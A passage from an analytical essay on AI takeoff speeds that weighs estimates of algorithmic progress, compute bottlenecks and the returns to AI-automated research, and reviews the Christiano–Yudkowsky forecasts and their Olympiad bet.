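Cotra had warned that she had spent the least time on this input. She relied mainly on a study of programs that recognize images, which found that the compute needed to match a 2012 program had halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate, with a halving every two to three years, because she expected a transformative AI to be harder to improve than an image classifier. Later research found instead that progress is slow on easy tasks, where researchers have already made most of the possible gains, and fast on difficult ones.

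The anchors did better than their critics expected, or at least did less harm. Google's language model PaLM passed the unadjusted childhood figure of 10^24 FLOP in 2022 and was nowhere near human level, so Cotra was right to raise that figure. Alexander also reports that keeping only the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the forecast, because the highest and lowest anchors had canceled out. He can't tell whether this was good judgment or luck.

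Alexander considers Yudkowsky half right. No new method has replaced deep learning, and progress has mostly followed measurable trends, as Cotra expected. But Yudkowsky had argued that AI would come before 2050 either because deep learning worked sooner than Cotra thought or because somebody found something better, and the first now looks likely. The one visible break in the trends was in 2024, when models began to reason at length before answering. Alexander thinks it was too small to matter on a scale of many factors of ten. A gain of that kind could matter a good deal for a takeoff that covers only one or two factors of ten.

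After his review, Alexander reported another weakness in *Open Thread 422*. Cotra had assumed that human-designed learning was about 300 times less efficient than the brain, partly from comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. David Schneider-Joseph noticed that these comparisons would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040, even though the figure was supposed to describe the algorithms of 2020. If algorithms get three times as efficient every year, the computing requirement changes by a factor of 3.5 billion over 20 years. The comparisons may be informative about human engineering in general, but not about where AI stood in a particular year.

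In 2025 John Crox updated Davidson's model, whose central scenario had put human-level AI at about 2040. Using Epoch AI's growth rates alone moved the date to late 2034. Crox also estimated that AI could already do about 2.5% of AI research tasks, which implied that human-level AI needs far less compute than Davidson had assumed. Together, the two changes moved the date to about 2030. Faster growth also shortens takeoff. Without an overhang or any help from AI in doing the research, covering a 10,000-fold distance takes just over seven years at 3.6-fold growth a year and just under four at 10.7-fold. The faster figure holds only while spending keeps rising and algorithms keep improving at that pace. If both slowed before AI reached the 20% mark, the original forecast of takeoff speed could prove more accurate than the original forecast of the date.

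## Whether better algorithms depend on more computing power

If spending on chips stops rising, better algorithms can keep AI improving only if researchers can find and use them on existing hardware. Davidson's model assumes they can. In the model, a method that triples efficiency does so whether it runs on ten chips or ten million.

Ngo had raised the problem in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020). Compute and insight are substitutes if more compute reduces the effect of an insight, and complements if more compute increases it.

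Suppose researchers write some knowledge of grammar into a program by hand, which saves it 10^22 FLOP of learning. Adding this knowledge is equivalent to doubling the compute if the largest training run uses 10^22 FLOP, but to only 1% more compute if runs have already reached 10^24 FLOP. In this case compute can substitute for insight, so each such insight matters less as compute grows, and progress is smoother.

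Now suppose the insight is a new network design. At 10^22 FLOP it works as well as the old design with 10 times the compute, and at 10^24 FLOP as well as the old design with 100 times the compute. The design and compute are complements, so if researchers find the design at 10^24 FLOP rather than 10^22, they get a 100-fold jump instead of a tenfold one. A method that is worth the same factor at every scale falls between complements and substitutes, and brings the same jump whenever researchers find it.

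Ngo guessed, with a lot of uncertainty, that algorithmic progress in AI had moved from being a substitute for compute towards being a complement to it. Researchers used to build knowledge of a particular field into their programs, which partly replaced compute, but now they mostly look for general methods that get more out of it. He thought the best historical comparisons would come from fields where a key resource was also getting exponentially cheaper, such as those that rely on DNA sequencing.

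### Estimating progress from published models

Researchers measure a new method by its compute-equivalent gain, which is the compute the old method needs to reach a given level of performance divided by the compute the new method needs to reach the same level.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated the gain for the whole field. They collected more than 400 language models that people had tested on three standard bodies of text, and had enough information to use 231 of them, published between 2012 and 2023. They then took the usual loss formula and let the parameters N and the training tokens D become more effective with each calendar year Y:

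N_eff = N × e^(a(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(b(Y − Y₀))

If a later model reaches the same error with fewer parameters and less text, the difference counts as algorithmic progress in the fit. By this measure, the compute needed for a given error halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a gain of about 2.7-fold a year. Extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, the gain from algorithms was about 22,000-fold, while physical compute grew about a millionfold.

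Ho and colleagues were cautious about the 22,000 figure. They never observed a gain of even 10,000-fold in their data, partly because nobody in 2014 trained language models with close to modern amounts of compute. Their preferred formula also assumes that better algorithms help small and large networks equally. They tried versions in which the benefit of scale changed over time, and these fitted the data almost as well.

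A formula that assumes algorithms improve at a constant yearly rate can be seriously misleading. Suppose somebody invents a design in 2017 that gains more from compute than the old one, and nobody has another good idea for six years. Compute keeps growing, so the new design's advantage over the old one widens each year. The formula would then show steady algorithmic progress long after the last new idea.

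### Retraining the old designs

Gundlach and colleagues looked for this effect by training networks themselves. The small experiments that Byrnes cited were only half of the study.

The researchers changed one component of a small transformer at a time, such as the way it represents word order or the procedure that adjusts its parameters. Most changes reduced the computing power needed by less than a factor of two. They also compared a modern transformer with an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time. All the changes together gave a 7.9-fold saving, whereas multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7. Anyone who multiplies the gains reported in different papers will therefore tend to overestimate the total.

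They then trained three designs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters: an LSTM, a modern transformer, and a "retro" transformer without several later refinements. With C for training compute, the reducible part of the error fell in proportion to

- C^−0.067 for the LSTM
- C^−0.089 for the retro transformer
- C^−0.093 for the modern transformer

The two transformers improve at nearly the same rate, so the later refinements help about as much in a large network as in a small one. The LSTM improves more slowly. When an LSTM gets ten times the compute, a modern transformer needs only 10^(0.067/0.093), or about 5.2, times as much to match the improvement. The transformer's advantage therefore grows about 1.9-fold with every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute. In the experiments, the advantage was 7.9-fold at an easy target and 29-fold at a harder one. Extrapolated to the compute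 levels of 2017, when the transformer appeared, it is about 77-fold.

Gundlach and colleagues found one other gain that grows with scale, and it required no new design. Under a rule that Jared Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, a developer with ten times the compute would make the model 5.4 times as large and train it on only 1.9 times as much text. Hoffmann's team later showed that both should grow about 3.2-fold. The two rules give similar results in fairly small training runs, so the error mattered little at first. At the compute levels of 2023, correcting it produced a 3.7-fold gain.

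Their estimate of total algorithmic progress for 2012–2023 is 3,360-fold. The switch from LSTMs to early transformers accounts for a factor of 352, the better rule for a factor of 3.7, and all the improvements that don't depend on scale for a factor of only 2.6. For a network trained with 10^16 FLOP, algorithmic progress over the same period might be only 20-fold. That is less than the 32-fold gain that a decade of Moore's law would give, with chip density doubling about every two years.

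The figure of 3,360 is much less certain than the finding that scale matters. It was extrapolated from experiments that ran for three days on eight graphics cards to training runs tens of thousands of times larger. If the gap between the LSTM's exponent and the transformer's were 25% smaller or larger, the total could be from 485 to 35,860, a range that includes Ho and colleagues' figure of 22,000. Few people have studied how to train LSTMs at large scale, so better settings might narrow the gap.

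However, the study may understate how much algorithmic gains depend on scale. It counts mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token, as a constant twofold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites one study that found a sevenfold gain at 10^22 FLOP and another that found a 20-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP. In both studies, the gain kept growing with compute.

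Even if the twofold figure is right, the measured rate of progress depends on the baseline. In a series of mixture-of-experts models that differ only in how much compute they get, the algorithms appear to improve by about 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with ordinary transformers.

### Training GPT-2 in less time

Progress since GPT-2 is harder to reconcile with the idea that better algorithms mostly need scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's prediction error by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so none of this gain came from replacing LSTMs. Matching GPT-2 also does not require a large training run by today's standards.

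Gundlach and colleagues allow much smaller factors for everything else. They put the gains that don't depend on scale at 2.6-fold, better ways of splitting text into tokens at about 1.7-fold, and better data at up to threefold. Multiplied together, these come to at most about 13-fold.

Part of the gap probably comes from what each study counts. Gundlach and colleagues include innovations only up to 2023. They also count arithmetic operations, whereas training time also falls when programmers get the same chips to do more operations a second. GPT-2 was also an early attempt at a new kind of model, so its training was probably far from the best possible in 2019. These explanations might account for much of the missing factor of 50, but nobody seems to have shown that they account for all of it.

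The result also fits another explanation for why gains have depended on scale. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies found methods suited to large training runs because they were looking for them as their compute grew. If compute stopped growing, companies would have a reason to look for better ways to use small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Researchers trying to reproduce GPT-2 cheaply have had much the same incentive.

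If this is wrong, and algorithms can't help without enough compute, the consequences could be severe. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme model in which ability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. With 100 units of compute, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles ability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A further to 1,000 has no effect. But if compute then grows tenfold, ability rises a hundredfold to 1,000,000. In such a world, an overhang could consist of good algorithms that can't improve ability until more compute is available.

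### Why falling prices give larger numbers

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the price of reaching a given benchmark score was falling 13-fold a year. This is the fastest rate among the estimates, and the least informative about what researchers could do with a fixed stock of chips.

The price of using an AI model can fall because hardware gets cheaper or because sellers decide to charge less. Developers can also use more compute in training so that the model needs less to run, for example by training a small network on far more text than the usual rule recommends, or by training it to imitate a larger one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, cites an estimate that cutting the compute per answer tenfold in this way takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute. Price drops achieved this way therefore don't come from better ideas alone.

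According to Tadepalli, *The Price of Progress* (2025) separates some of these causes for models that anyone can download. Each year, hardware improved about 1.3-fold, and better algorithms made a given score on PhD-level science questions about 3.2-fold cheaper to reach (plausible range 1.5 to 6.8). If those figures applied to the 13-fold fall, the remaining causes would account for roughly another threefold a year. This division is rough because the two estimates cover different models and dates.

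| Estimate | What it measures | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Price of a given benchmark score | 13-fold |
| *The Price of Progress* | The part of the price fall due to algorithms | 3.2-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | Training compute for a given error, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Training time to match GPT-2, 2019–2026 | 2.5-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Gain over LSTMs at the compute of notable models, 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold |
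| Gundlach and colleagues | The same, with compute held at 10^16 FLOP | 1.3-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Only the gains that don't depend on scale | 1.1-fold |

Most of the spread in the estimates comes from two choices. Counting savings that required additional hardware or training raises the estimate, and holding compute fixed lowers it. The estimates in the middle agree fairly well, but they don't all measure the same thing. Two of them measure how efficiently developers can repeat something AI could already do, which may be easier than getting a new ability from the same chips.

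For an overhang, a 3.2-fold yearly gain mainly affects how many copies of a system a company can run. If a company's chips could run 580,000 copies of a human-level model, a year of such progress would let them run about 1.9 million, but each copy would be no more capable.

### How much of the progress is better data

None of the estimates based on prediction error cleanly separates the effect of better algorithms from that of better training text. Ho and colleagues say their method can't distinguish the two. Beren Millidge argued in 2025 that most algorithmic progress is really data progress, including gains from removing poor text from training sets and from companies' heavy spending on data for the later stages of training.

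Direct comparisons suggest that data matters but can't explain everything. Gundlach and colleagues cite a study of training sets whose creators claimed that their best one cut the compute needed tenfold. Most older collections of web text were within a factor of three of one another.

Better data can substitute for compute or complement it. Forethought cites a paper claiming that filtering text helps when compute is scarce, but that a developer with enough compute does best without filtering. Reinforcement learning probably complements compute, because training can only strengthen successful attempts if the model sometimes succeeds. In 100 attempts, a model that succeeds one time in ten will produce about ten successes, while one that succeeds one time in a million will almost always produce none. Forethought therefore expects the gains from reinforcement learning to grow with scale, although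 nobody has measured this cleanly.

If Millidge is right, a sudden algorithmic overhang is less likely. A new idea can spread through a company in a day, but people need longer to collect text, write problems and build environments in which a model can practice. Cunningham and colleagues think better filtering is probably a one-time gain, but that data for the later stages of training could keep improving and AI systems could help produce it. Using AI this way would shorten the work, but it would take compute that the company could have used for something else.

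### The size of an overhang with fixed chips

If chips were fixed and researchers got no extra help from AI, covering Davidson's 10,000-fold distance would take about 9 years if algorithms improved 2.7-fold a year, and about 35 years if they improved 1.3-fold. AI systems that do research could shorten both times, if their contribution is large enough to sustain itself.

The same difference affects how well a legal limit on training runs would hold. If algorithms improve threefold a year regardless of scale, a run at the limit after five years could do what would have taken 243 times as much compute at the start. At 1.3-fold a year, the factor is less than 4. The draft treaty on superintelligence would limit runs to 10^24 FLOP. It would also restrict AI research, partly because it assumes the threefold figure. Forethought concludes that if most gains need scale, the limit would work better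 than the draft assumes and the research restrictions would be less necessary.

The outlook is worse if compute keeps growing while governments try to hold algorithms back. The proposal AI 2040 would let training runs grow from 10^26 to 10^32 FLOP by 2035 while slowing algorithmic progress. Forethought points out that a method that gives a threefold gain today might give a 100-fold gain on that much hardware, which is Ngo's complementary case. For example, Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that the transformer would have brought a gain of at least 352-fold if it had been invented in 2023, compared with about 77-fold in 2017.

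But somebody would probably have invented the transformer before then. Forethought argues that as compute grows, a scale-dependent method becomes harder to overlook. In 2026, a badly built transformer might beat an LSTM by a factor of 100 instead of 1,000, but researchers would still notice. So when insight and compute are complements, a late discovery causes a bigger jump, but a long delay is less likely. Very large jumps would mostly require something that kept researchers from trying new methods at full scale, such as a ban that later collapsed.

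A method that outperforms others only at large scale looks unremarkable in the small experiments that small groups can run, so companies with big clusters are likely to recognize it first. This makes a small team with few chips somewhat less likely to overtake everyone else, unless it finds an approach as different from language models as the one Byrnes expects.

Past rates may also be a poor guide to what researchers would find with far more compute than anyone has yet used. Forethought compares scale-dependent methods to separate pools of ideas, each of which researchers can explore only once they have enough compute. If the world stopped adding chips when training runs had reached 10^32 FLOP, researchers could explore pools that are out of reach at 10^27. Progress on fixed hardware might then be much faster than the low estimates. It could also be slower, if the new pools hold fewer ideas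 than the old ones.

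## Whether AI research can speed itself up without more chips

People did nearly all the research behind these rates of progress. If AI systems take over that work, each software improvement lets the same chips run more or better AI researchers, which can find the next improvement sooner. Natural selection had no such feedback loop, because cleverer apes didn't make mutations more frequent or more useful. Human culture came closer to having one, since writing and schools helped people learn faster, but it left the brain almost unchanged.

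Using AI to improve AI doesn't guarantee that progress will accelerate, because researchers tend to find the easiest ideas first. Progress speeds up only if the supply of research grows faster than the amount of research each new improvement requires.

### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

Economists describe this race with a growth equation, which Tadepalli and others apply to AI:

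dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1 − β)

A is the quality of AI software, meaning how much research a fixed stock of chips can do with it. R is research effort, and δ is a constant that sets the pace. The exponent λ is at most 1, because people who work at the same time duplicate some of one another's work. β is above zero if ideas get harder to find as software improves. Dividing both sides by A gives

growth rate of A = δ × R^λ / A^β

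Growth stays constant only if R^λ rises as fast as A^β. Each doubling of cumulative research effort then produces λ/β doublings of A. This ratio, r, is called the returns to research.

If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, R is proportional to A, so the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ − β). The growth rate rises as software improves only if λ is greater than β, meaning r is above 1. Each doubling of cumulative research effort then more than doubles the supply of research. If r is below 1, each doubling of software takes longer than the one before.

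Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) shows how progress could speed up or slow down, using the example of an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, software is efficient enough to run two such researchers on the same chips. Progress then slows if each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, because the number of researchers only doubles, but it speeds up if each doubling takes one and a half times as many.

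| Doubling | AI researchers at work | Papers needed, r = 0.63 | Months | Papers needed, r = 1.71 | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2nd | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3rd | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| 4th | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.75 | 0.8 |

Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but when r is 1.71, each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the last. The first takes 2 months, so the total stays below 2 / (1 − 0.75) = 8 months however many doublings there are. Real software would reach some limit before then.

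Progress below the threshold can still be very fast for a while. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes 30 days, the next four take about 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would improve 32-fold in 300 days, even with progress slowing throughout. Takeoff speed therefore depends both on how much AI speeds up research at the start and on whether r is above 1.

### Estimates of the returns

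Forethought looked at r in fields with existing estimates of both the growth of research effort and the progress it produced. The central estimates were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for image recognition, 1.6 for reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard type of logic problem. These figures measure efficiency and mostly leave out new abilities and improvements developers make after the main training run, so Forethought raised its guess for AI software to between 1 and 4.

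It then lowered the guess to between 0.5 and 2, because the past gains came while researchers were getting more computing power for experiments and reaching new scales of hardware.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, made similar adjustments one at a time. They started from 1.4 for image recognition, doubled it to 2.8 to account for new abilities, and raised it to 4 to account for improvements after training. They then reduced it to 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because there would be no new scales of hardware to explore, and to 1.2 because returns will probably have worsened by 2030. The final figure is close to the first only because large upward and downward adjustments nearly cancel. Their range is 0.4 to 3.6.

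To estimate the initial speedup, Davidson and Houlden imagine AI that can replace every human researcher with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. Surveys of researchers and a simple economic model suggested that this would make software progress about 10 to 28 times as fast. Davidson and Houlden chose a more cautious median of 8, partly because weaker AI would already have found some of the easy improvements.

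With compute held fixed, they put the chance of fitting more than three years of AI progress into one year at about 60%, and more than ten years at about 20%. These are years of total progress at recent rates, including the part that came from more compute, so software alone would have to make six years of its usual progress to equal three years of total progress. They don't expect 30 years' worth without a major change of method, such as the one Byrnes predicts.

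Training time could also slow the loop, because a new system can't help with research until its training finishes, which may take months. Forethought answers that developers can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If software becomes 30 times as efficient, they can cut a two-month run to 20 days and still train with ten times the effective compute. Training time would then delay an explosion rather than prevent it, provided that developers can keep shortening the runs.

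### Experiments as a bottleneck

Davidson and Houlden cut r by only a quarter, from 4 to 3, because compute for experiments would no longer grow. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, make a case for a much larger cut. AI companies spend about two-thirds of their research money on compute. If they divide the money sensibly, 1% more labor should raise research output by about a third of a percent. With compute fixed, doubling the number of AI researchers would increase output by 26%, and r would fall to a third of its previous value.

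This puts all of Ho and Whitfill's own estimates below 1. If Davidson and Houlden had cut r by two-thirds at that step, their median would have been about 0.5 instead of 1.2. The disagreement over experiments is therefore large enough to move the estimate across the threshold.

Ho and Whitfill's calculation assumes that labor and compute each keep the same importance however lopsided the mix becomes. The elasticity of substitution, σ, describes the other cases. If σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, and enough labor can make up for a shortage of compute. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of compute eventually holds research back no matter how much labor AI supplies. An explosion would then require each discovery to make the next one easier, in which case a fixed team of people could start an explosion without any AI.

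Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They examined how research compute per employee changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. Their estimate was 2.58, which makes compute and labor strong substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu then measured the second input as the number of near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, because researchers may need larger experiments to learn anything useful about larger models. A laboratory with 100 times the research compute can run no more full-scale experiments than before if its latest model also takes 100 times as much compute to train. With this measure, they estimated σ at −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean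 that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The estimates disagree because one uses the price of computation, which fell, and the other uses the price of a frontier experiment, which rose. In both, companies spent a growing share of their research money on compute. If compute was getting cheaper, this suggests they were using it in place of labor. If each experiment was getting more expensive, even relative to wages, it suggests they couldn't do without experiments.

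Neither estimate is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had 27 observations, one for each company and year, and estimated many of the wages from job postings and similar sources. They also assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute. This means the number of full-scale experiments a company can run never changes, and they warn that the assumption could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate fell to 0.89, just below the threshold, when they calculated compute prices differently.

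Counting frontier experiments still seems sensible. Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the algorithmic improvements that help most at scale also take the most compute to find and test. But developers can sometimes use small models to predict how a large one will perform, as OpenAI did for GPT-4, and AI researchers with plenty of time to think could design better experiments and stop unpromising ones early.

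Even if compute and labor are complements, research could speed up a great deal before the shortage of compute stopped it. If the two inputs matter equally at the start, unlimited labor can raise research output by at most a factor of 2^(σ/(1 − σ)), where σ is the elasticity of substitution between them. The limit is only 2 if σ is 0.5, but Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, gives about 30 if σ is 0.83. At 30 times the current speed, AI would make 30 years' worth of software progress in a year, and the eventual limit on acceleration would make little difference to a government trying to keep up.

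A commenter on *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* doubts that the limit is as low as strong complementarity implies. Compute for experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, and frontier research labor by only three or four. If research needed the two in nearly fixed proportions, more compute should have become nearly worthless, yet companies keep buying it. Davidson accepted this as an objection to models that use raw compute. He thought it was weaker against models based on near-frontier experiments, because companies may now be able to run fewer of those than before.

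The same commenter imagines a company with OpenAI's computers but staff who think a tenth as fast, the best of them only as good as OpenAI's median technical employee. Such a company would surely make much slower progress. It would be an odd coincidence if better and faster thinking helped a lot up to the level of OpenAI's present staff and hardly at all beyond it. I therefore find a very low ceiling on the speedup hard to believe, though I can't tell from this argument whether the speedup would be tenfold or hundredfold.

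### Efficiency and the share of research AI can do

In the basic equation, many weak researchers are equivalent to a few strong ones. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. His model therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, how much of that work it does per unit of compute. A software intelligence explosion requires both to improve fast enough.

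If only efficiency improves, people become the bottleneck. Tadepalli's central value for substitution between tasks is 0.61. At that value, unlimited AI labor can make research at most about 6 times as productive if it covers half the tasks, and about 370 times if it covers 90%. Davidson's 2023 model uses the same formula with slightly easier substitution. If only capability improves, a fixed amount of AI labor has to cover more tasks, and eventually the supply of labor stops growing.

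Each kind of progress has its own returns, and both have to be above 1. Tadepalli estimates the returns on efficiency by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of research staff. These rates are 0.92 and 0.86 a year on a logarithmic scale, so the ratio is 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks showing which ones AI can do. Tadepalli uses the time horizon measured by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. The time horizon is how long a task would take a human if AI succeeds at it in half of its attempts, and it has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. From this and data on how long tasks take people, he calculates that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that only humans could do before. After removing the progress that came from more training compute, he gets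 capability returns of 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

In 49% of 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from their plausible ranges, the returns to capability and efficiency were both above 1. In another 37%, only the returns to capability were above 1, and in 7%, only the returns to efficiency were. Efficiency had the lower returns in 80% of the simulations. Tadepalli warns that 49% isn't the probability of an explosion, since it depends on how he chose the ranges.

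The efficiency result depends heavily on which measurements go into it. Half the weight comes from the falling cost of running models, which by itself would give returns of 1.36. A sixth comes from gains that don't depend on scale, which would give only 0.10. For research staff, Tadepalli uses growth at leading companies, where staff numbers have more than doubled each year. Research and engineering staff across the whole sector grew by only about 23% a year, and using that figure would raise the efficiency returns above 4. Counting compute for experiments as part of research effort would lower them to 0.8.

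The capability estimate looks more comfortable but requires a long extrapolation. Tadepalli fits the distribution of longer tasks to 15 examples that took people more than four hours, the longest of which took 18.5 hours. A research project can last months and require judgments that nobody can score automatically.

The most important omission in Tadepalli's model is compute for training and experiments. The model includes only the chips that run AI researchers, so it can't show whether a shortage of experiments would prevent an explosion. Its 49% is best understood as a result about AI labor without that bottleneck. But the model also leaves out the complete automation of research, and it counts superhuman judgment about what to study only as a gain in efficiency. If AI develops such judgment, the model could understate how fast research would go.

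### How close current systems are

Cunningham and colleagues approach the same question through the help that AI already gives researchers. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. For the loop to sustain itself, the product of three quantities has to be above 1:

returns to research × gain in research effort per index point × index points gained from better algorithms

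The estimate for the returns to research is 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. Scaling data suggest that the index rises by 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural log of algorithmic efficiency, or about 4.5 points per doubling. To keep progress going, that gain would have to double research effort, so each point has to raise research effort by about 15%.

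The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Evidence from that time did not clearly show that AI made engineers more productive. In 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain in research productivity over the same 16 points.

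Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high. People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and faster engineering speeds up only part of research. But 9% is an average over a period in which the gain per point was probably rising. If the gain had risen steadily from zero, the latest points would have added about 17% each, which is above the threshold. So the calculation suggests that the loop was too weak over the period as a whole, but it provides little evidence about the newest models.

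Other evidence is mixed. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months, which suggests it found them useful. But when METR had AI agents speed up the training of a small language model, their progress leveled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run, while human researchers kept finding improvements at higher levels of spending. The agents seem to have quickly used up the easy ideas, at least in that one experiment.

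The loop might also work well for a while and then stop. Suppose AI can make the calculations behind half the cost of training more efficient, but can't improve the other half. Even unlimited progress on the first half would only double overall efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues expect such growth spurts, especially where AI can easily check its own results. They also find it plausible that AI's progress will accelerate in optimizing algorithms and in mathematics before it does in less clearly defined work. Laboratories could then see very rapid progress on narrow tasks while the abilities that matter most to the wider economy improved much more slowly.

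All these models hold the number of chips fixed, as a deliberately strict test. In practice, more capable AI brings in more revenue, companies spend it on chips, and the extra compute improves AI further. This slower loop could help to sustain an acceleration that software alone couldn't. The fixed-chip condition matters most for whether a takeoff could happen within months, because factories and power stations take longer than that to build.

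### What the feedback loop takes from evolution

Human evolution is mainly evidence about β, the parameter in the growth equation that measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. Selection pressure didn't grow with the intelligence it produced. If it was constant while brains improved at a steady percentage rate, β must have been close to zero. Returns would then have been enormous, and a self-improving AI would progress explosively. Yudkowsky makes a similar argument from the hominid record.

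But stronger selection over time could also explain the fossil record, and nobody knows by what percentage each change improved a hominid's thinking. The record can be evidence against extremely steep diminishing returns, but we can't use it to distinguish r = 0.8 from r = 1.2, and much of the dispute about AI is over values in that range. Measurements of AI research are more relevant, though they are poor.

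Evolution also bears on whether compute and thinking can replace each other. In the exchange about slow-thinking staff, Davidson points out that evolution had almost no "cognitive labor" and still produced intelligence by trying a huge number of things. This shows that many experiments can make up for a lack of insight. An intelligence explosion on a fixed supply of chips would need insight to make up for a lack of experiments, and evolution gives no evidence on whether it can.

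Biology is more useful for estimating how long an acceleration could last. Forethought notes that humans are presumably just the first species on Earth able to do science, so there is no reason to expect progress to stop near the human level. Davidson and Houlden suppose that the first AI able to automate AI research takes 10^28 FLOP to train, compared with about 10^24 for a person's lifetime learning. Matching human efficiency would therefore be a 10,000-fold improvement in training efficiency.

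Davidson and Houlden expect that software could go well beyond that. A brain has perhaps 10^14 synapses but takes in only about a billion pieces of data in 30 years, at one a second. By the scaling rules for language models, that is far too little data for a network of its size, and a computer doesn't have to finish learning within a human lifespan. They estimate the room for improvement at 6 to 16 factors of ten, though they call much of this guesswork. Their forecast depends heavily on where in that range the limit falls. With effective compute growing about tenfold a year, fitting ten years of progress into one would take ten factors of ten. If the limit is only six away, software would reach it before then, even if r started well above 1.

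## What AI progress from 2020 to 2026 shows about smooth and sudden change

People who expect a smooth takeoff and people who expect a sharp one also disagreed about the years leading up to it. No intelligence explosion has happened, so we can't measure one, but there is now enough of a record of those earlier years to compare with what each side expected.

### What each side expected before takeoff

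In September 2021 Yudkowsky went through Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* line by line and then argued with him directly. Christiano expected AI to be transforming the world, and probably alarming everyone, some years before the most powerful systems existed. Yudkowsky expected much less change by then, because he thought regulation would keep many useful systems from having much effect. He pointed out that designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day achieves little when most of the delay is bureaucratic.

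He accepted that powerful systems have precursors. In Chicago, a pile that almost sustained a nuclear chain reaction came only an hour before the first reactor that did. Whatever happened with AI, he expected people to find some smooth trend in it afterwards, and he thought this would prove very little.

In 2023 Christiano restated the disagreement in terms of AI revenue. If takeoff is slow, general AI systems should bring in tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth becomes explosive. If it is fast, their annual revenue at that point could be anywhere from $10 million to $10 trillion, a range of six factors of ten. Suppose someone who expects fast takeoff spreads the probability evenly over those six factors. Each tenfold rise in revenue without explosive growth then rules out a sixth of the original probability. If revenue reaches $1 billion a year, a third is ruled out, which shifts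 the odds towards slow takeoff by a factor of 3/2. At $100 billion, two thirds is ruled out, and the total shift is a factor of 3.

Christiano thought that cost might be a more robust measure than revenue. The $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026 is 3.7 orders of magnitude above $10 million, which would shift the odds against fast takeoff by a factor of about 2.6. Someone who initially gave fast takeoff a 33% chance would lower that to 16%.

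Byrnes objected that a belief in fast takeoff doesn't predict how much ordinary AI will earn, any more than the conservation of energy predicts how quickly tritium decays. He also thought it had long been obvious that ordinary AI could earn $1 billion a year, since the translation industry alone was supposedly worth $60 billion. Christiano replied that anyone who expects a fast takeoff must expect earlier AI not to transform the world, and so needs some opinion about how far it will get. That seems right, but a believer in fast takeoff who had always expected earlier AI to earn up to a few trillion dollars would have no reason to change their mind yet.

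### The Olympiad bet

Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding anything to bet on. Yudkowsky named several events that he thought were more likely if Christiano was right, such as the world economy doubling in four years or someone spending $10 trillion to train one model, but none of these would settle their disagreement until very late.

Christiano and Yudkowsky did find one prediction with an early deadline, about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for high school students. Under the terms in Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, an AI built before the contest had to be capable of winning gold, within the time limits, in one of the years from 2022 to 2025. Christiano gave this an 8% chance and Yudkowsky at least 16%. Metaculus forecasters gave a stricter version of the challenge about an 8% chance, and their median date for it was 2039.

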